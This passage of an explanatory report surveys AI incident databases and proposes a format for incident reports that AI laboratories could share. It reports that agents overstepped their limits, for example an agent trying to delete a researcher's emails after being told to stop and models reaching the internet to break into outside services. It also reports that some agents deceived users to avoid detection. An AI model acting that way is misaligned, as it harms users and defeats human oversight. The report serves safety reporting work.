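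Only 11 of the 148 new incidents fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta researcher who had told it to stop. In another, a group allegedly used Google's Gemini to build fraudulent websites. The category therefore includes both AI systems that exceeded their limits and systems that did what their users wanted, and a laboratory searching it for lessons has to separate the two itself.

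AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works similarly. The public submits cases, and editors filter them before publication. It aims to make algorithms more transparent to citizens and consumers as well as researchers, so it also records disputes over how organisations use them. It held more than 1,000 entries by the end of 2023.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is far larger because software does nearly all the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

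1. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. Language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label each article separately. If most of the articles get a different label, the group takes that label.
3. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
4. Software compares the new entry with existing ones and merges those that seem to describe the same event.

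In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,600 entries. The OECD does not independently verify the news stories behind them. It gives two figures for how many entries it adds each day, about 10 and about 30. Even at the lower rate, it would have added more than 900 in the three months in which the AI Incident Database added 148.

The gap partly reflects what the software counts as a hazard. The hazards it logged that September included a warning from China's minister of state security, a United Nations official's call for regulation, and an agreement between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development. None of these was an event that nearly caused harm, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

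MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, accepts incident reports from anyone, so its scheme does not depend on news coverage. It then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports (MITRE, 2024). The form records the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected, in a data format based on a standard that security teams already use. The form suits attacks on AI systems better than attacks carried out by them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies in MITRE's separate public collection, but does not give the number of private reports.

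The *Agent Incident Registry*, which the AI security company Enkrypt AI launched in 2026, has fields closer to what laboratories need than older collections do. It records what an agent did, what it could access, and whether a safeguard existed and worked. Each record includes a sentence quoted from a source, so readers can check at least part of it.

### What the collections miss

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents these databases capture. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that counts from the AI Incident Database are probably too low, because the database relies on public media reports. In aviation, researchers have estimated the share captured for at least one kind of event. Wei and Heim cite a finding that the FAA's reporting systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial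 aircraft.

The counts also depend on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton deliberately searched its local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorts the Monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that press attention is rising for some and intermittent or declining for others. These trends are useful for studying the press, but a harm can continue after coverage of it declines.

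Incidents in laboratories are especially easy to miss. A collection based on news reports could not have included Anthropic's January intrusion before September, because it was not public knowledge until then.

The databases also differ in how they classify the incidents they find. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) compared 12 databases and frameworks and found that none recorded everything they considered essential. Technical details were scarce, and few of the 12 had a systematic way to rate severity. Kevin Paeth and four colleagues concluded in 2024 that some disagreement is unavoidable, after reviewing more than 750 cases in the AI Incident Database and two classification schemes that researchers had applied to them. Editors who work from incomplete news reports often have to guess. The OECD's conflicting labels for the July incidents are a smaller example of this problem.

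### What one database entry leaves out

In August 2026, the Monitor published *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, an entry the OECD marks as AI-generated. According to its summary, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot "autonomously escaped controlled testing environments" and broke into outside services.

"Escaped" is a fair word for what OpenAI's agents did, since they broke through a barrier, but it is wrong for Anthropic's models, which had used an open path to the internet, according to Anthropic in July.

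| Fact | OECD entry | Anthropic's July account | What another laboratory could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the internet | The models escaped | Staff had left a connection open by mistake | Test for a live connection before each run |
| Test environment | No supplier named | Irregular supplied it | Ask Irregular whether its own tests have the same fault |
| Instructions | None described | The prompt ruled out internet access but set no limits on where to search | Tell the agent which systems it may touch |
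| Models | Four companies, but no model names | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Search past runs of the same models |
| Safeguards | None described | The filters of the released products were off, but the models had their usual safety training | Decide whether the test needs the filters off |
| Discovery | None described | Staff searched 141,006 old runs, and the victims they reached had noticed nothing | Search its own old runs without waiting for a complaint |

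A laboratory with only the OECD entry might spend months building a stronger sandbox. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped Anthropic's models, because nobody had closed the connection.

News coverage can keep this distinction. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported that the model in the AISI case did not escape its sandbox. An automated summary of several such cases can easily lose the distinction by using the same dramatic verb for all of them.

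The entry also makes counting harder, because it combines the conduct of four companies' models in one record, and at least four other entries cover some of the same events. A count of entries would therefore match neither the number of incidents nor the number of companies. One of the overlapping entries, dated 14 September, also lists the country as Israel, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both American.

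Anthropic's account is not a neutral standard either, and the company later withdrew part of its explanation. But the account, unlike the OECD entry, gave enough detail for others to question it.

### What METR learned from the companies

METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

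METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases collected for that report, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Their sources were:

- METR's own tests of the companies' models, for 18;
- documents that Anthropic had published about its models, for 21;
- an OpenAI blog post, for three;
- companies that shared a case privately and anonymously, for two.

Access to the models therefore added a good deal, but the companies' unpublished incident records added very little. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Anthropic's January intrusion was a serious case that nobody had yet caught.

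METR scored each case on two scales defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These scales are more informative than a label such as "incident" or "hazard", because they separate an agent that openly breaks a rule from one that hides what it did.

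The method has two weaknesses. First, Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the scoring, although seven of the cases came from Anthropic's document about that same model. METR published its instructions to the grader, so others can repeat the scoring with a different grader. METR notes that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The second weakness is that a case in which an agent had successfully erased the evidence would probably not be on the list, which weakens this conclusion.

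The list also leaves out incidents that a laboratory should record. An agent that damages a real company because it mistook the company for a fictional one has not deliberately acted against anyone's intentions, but the damage is the same as if it had.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven dimensions. The table's last column applies them to reports that AI laboratories might share with one another.

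| Dimension | Options | Suitable choice for sharing between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside organisations or governments | Laboratories and their suppliers, to a trusted third party |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security together, because one event can be both |
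| How far the risk has developed | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Everything except flaws that nothing has yet exposed |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, alongside any legal duty |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that the third party can ask questions |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, with a published summary |

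A reporting system built for learning is hard to use for accountability as well, but a laboratory can serve both goals with one investigation. It can keep one full factual record and prepare different versions of it for the victim, other laboratories, the regulator and the public.

The laboratory should keep engineers' confidential accounts of their own mistakes separate from the full record, because engineers may write less candidly if they know a regulator may read what they write.

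Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, because they may know different things, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It wants all three to follow a common standard, because inconsistent records are hard to combine.

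### What CSET would put in a report

Dixon and Frase propose that standard in their paper for CSET. Besides the databases, they studied seven reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their list has nine components:

- whether the event was an incident or a near miss;
- the type of harm, such as physical, financial or psychological;
- the technical and human factors that contributed;
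- severity, including the number of people exposed, how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can undo it;
- technical documents about the model, the system and the training data;
- the purpose, dates, place and existing safeguards;
- the people and organisations involved;
- the response;
- the ethical impact.

This is a good general list, but it was not designed for test agents. It has no separate fields for how the laboratory discovered the incident, whether the agent found an open path or broke a barrier, or when somebody told the victim. Those facts explain much of what went wrong in 2026. A formal assessment of ethical impact, however, can wait until the urgent work is finished.

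A report also needs space for a plain narrative. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon describe how American banks had to complete a rigid form for every transaction over $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later form for suspicious activity added free text and categories that officials could update. The data were messier but much better for detecting new kinds of crime. An AI laboratory has the same reason to combine fixed fields with a narrative, because the next agent may do something that fits no existing category.

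### A model report

Frase and Dixon suggest that the public see summaries and trends, and that regulators and auditors see the analysis of individual cases. The table below extends this to victims and other laboratories. "Own part" means information about the affected party's own systems or data.

| Field | Why it is needed | Affected party | Peer laboratories | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
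| Report number, version and date | Prevents double counting and identifies the latest text | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Type of event: harm, broken limit or near miss | Allows comparison without treating every event as equally serious | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Times of the first warning, first outside effect, detection, containment and notices | Shows where the delay occurred | Full | Full | Full | Full |
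| Who or what detected the event | Shows which checks work | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Model, version and safeguards | Lets others search for the same behaviour | Full | Full | Full | Full for released models; a description for others |
| Task, instructions and permitted limits | Shows what the agent was supposed to do | Summary | Full | Full | Summary |
| Test environment and supplier | Lets the supplier's other customers check their own tests | Summary | Full | Full | Summary |
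| Path: left open, broken through or unknown | Determines which repair is needed | Full for own part | Type at once; details after repair | Full | Type at once; details after repair |
| The agent's actions and their effects | Tells the victim what to repair and shows how severe the event was | Full for own part | Summary | Full | Summary |
| Identity of those affected | Allows notice and follow-up | Own part | None without consent | Full | None without consent |
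| What stopped the event | Separates a working safeguard from luck | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Causes: established, suspected and still to be tested | Keeps a theory from becoming accepted as fact | Summary | Full | Full | Summary |
| Transcripts and network logs | Let outsiders check the account | Own part | Redacted | Full | Redacted extracts |
| Search for similar events: method and number of runs | Shows how much "none found" is worth | Summary | Full | Full | Full |
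| Repairs, restart conditions and the person responsible | Lets others check that the work happened | Summary | Full | Full | Summary, without junior staff's names |
| Withheld information | Shows readers where the gaps are | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Corrections | Shows what has changed and why | Full | Full | Full | Full |

The laboratory should not delay a warning until it can fill in every field. "Unknown" is a useful entry if the report also gives the date of the next update.

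Early versions of a report should keep the field for causes short. The field for similar events should be longer than laboratories usually make it, so that it can describe how they searched. "We found no other cases" could mean that someone read ten transcripts or that software searched every run for a year.

### When to withhold information

**Unpatched flaws.** A public report should not describe a software flaw that attackers could still use. Security researchers often give the software's maker a fixed time to repair a flaw, commonly 90 days, before they publish the details. Other laboratories that run the same software cannot safely wait that long, so the reporting laboratory can privately tell them which product to isolate without explaining how the attack works.

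A company harmed by an incident may reasonably fear that publicity will attract more attackers or worry its customers. In July, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved, but promised a lightly redacted version of one. Removing a name may not be enough, because the date, industry and type of data may together identify a small company. The victim should therefore see the public version before publication and be able to point out such details, but not to remove unfavourable facts about the laboratory or delay a warning that others need.

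Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information. A developer can usually protect its training methods while disclosing the instructions the agent received and the faults in the test. If a secret method seems to have caused the behaviour, the regulator should see the details and the public should know that such details exist. Peer laboratories are also competitors, so the developer may need to give them a description of the fault instead of the original training material.

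McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames companies' failure to share incidents on their fear of lawsuits. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, points out that a detailed and honest account of harm is exactly what a claimant's lawyer would want to obtain. McGregor advises companies to collect incident reports internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. McGregor also suggests that governments start with reports of security incidents, which they already have established ways of collecting.

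The advice to companies is realistic, and following it is better than keeping no record. But other laboratories would learn little if every company did only that. Withholding the facts may also protect a company less than its lawyers hope. American law generally protects confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a court may still order the company to produce its logs. A company can reasonably withhold its lawyers' opinions about fault, but it has a much weaker case for withholding the date it discovered an intrusion.

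### How to mark what is missing

METR states in its risk report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is more informative than no statement, but METR also acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark every removal. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, and cannot tell which passages the companies changed.

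Until they approved the use of their information, the companies could also leave the project without a public announcement, so readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company took part and withdrew. However, METR kept control of the final text. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

An incident report should include a note wherever information is withheld. The note can be brief: "Company name withheld at its request. The regulator has the full text. Next review: 1 March 2027." It should state what kind of information is missing, why, who decided to withhold it, who has seen the original and when the decision will be reviewed. If a conclusion depends on the missing material, the note should state that too. When even the existence of a flaw is sensitive, the laboratory can leave the note out of the public version until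 the flaw is fixed, but the regulator's copy should include it from the start.

### Near misses and corrections

Dixon and Frase would require reports of incidents and near misses but keep reports of hazards voluntary. They define hazards as unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, and warn that reports of every risk and unsafe condition could overwhelm the system. A laboratory can limit the burden by using a shorter form for near misses and sending peers a combined report every three months, unless a near miss reveals an urgent danger.

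The most useful field in a near-miss report records what stopped the event. In the AISI case, the maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code. In Philadelphia, a spam filter caught the false tip. The laboratory had not designed either safeguard. A laboratory that records only "no harm" may wrongly conclude that its own controls worked.

Incident reports need a fixed procedure for corrections because the first account is often wrong. Anthropic added a dated note to its July post when it corrected the name of a test, but it published more important changes separately in September. Someone who had saved only the July post could easily miss them.

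Automated databases make this problem worse. The OECD's software adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event first appears, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A correction published six weeks later may look like a new incident while the original summary stays wrong. Laboratories should put the report number on every version, keep earlier versions available, and send corrections to everyone who received the original, including any database that lists the case. Five working days after confirming an error is a reasonable deadline for sending corrections, but laboratories should tell a victim immediately if the error affects what they need to repair.

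The lecturer's group could use the same form. Suppose it has restarted its experiment, and its new monitor blocks the agent from using a second stranger's password. The group files a near-miss report, records that the monitor stopped the login, and still warns the owner, because the password remains exposed in public code. A week later, the group searches older runs and finds that the agent had used the same password before the monitor was installed. The group issues a second version of the report that reclassifies the event from a near miss to an incident, gives the date of the earlier login, and explains why the first search missed it. It phones the owner the same day, because changing the password is no longer enough and someone must check what the agent did in the account.
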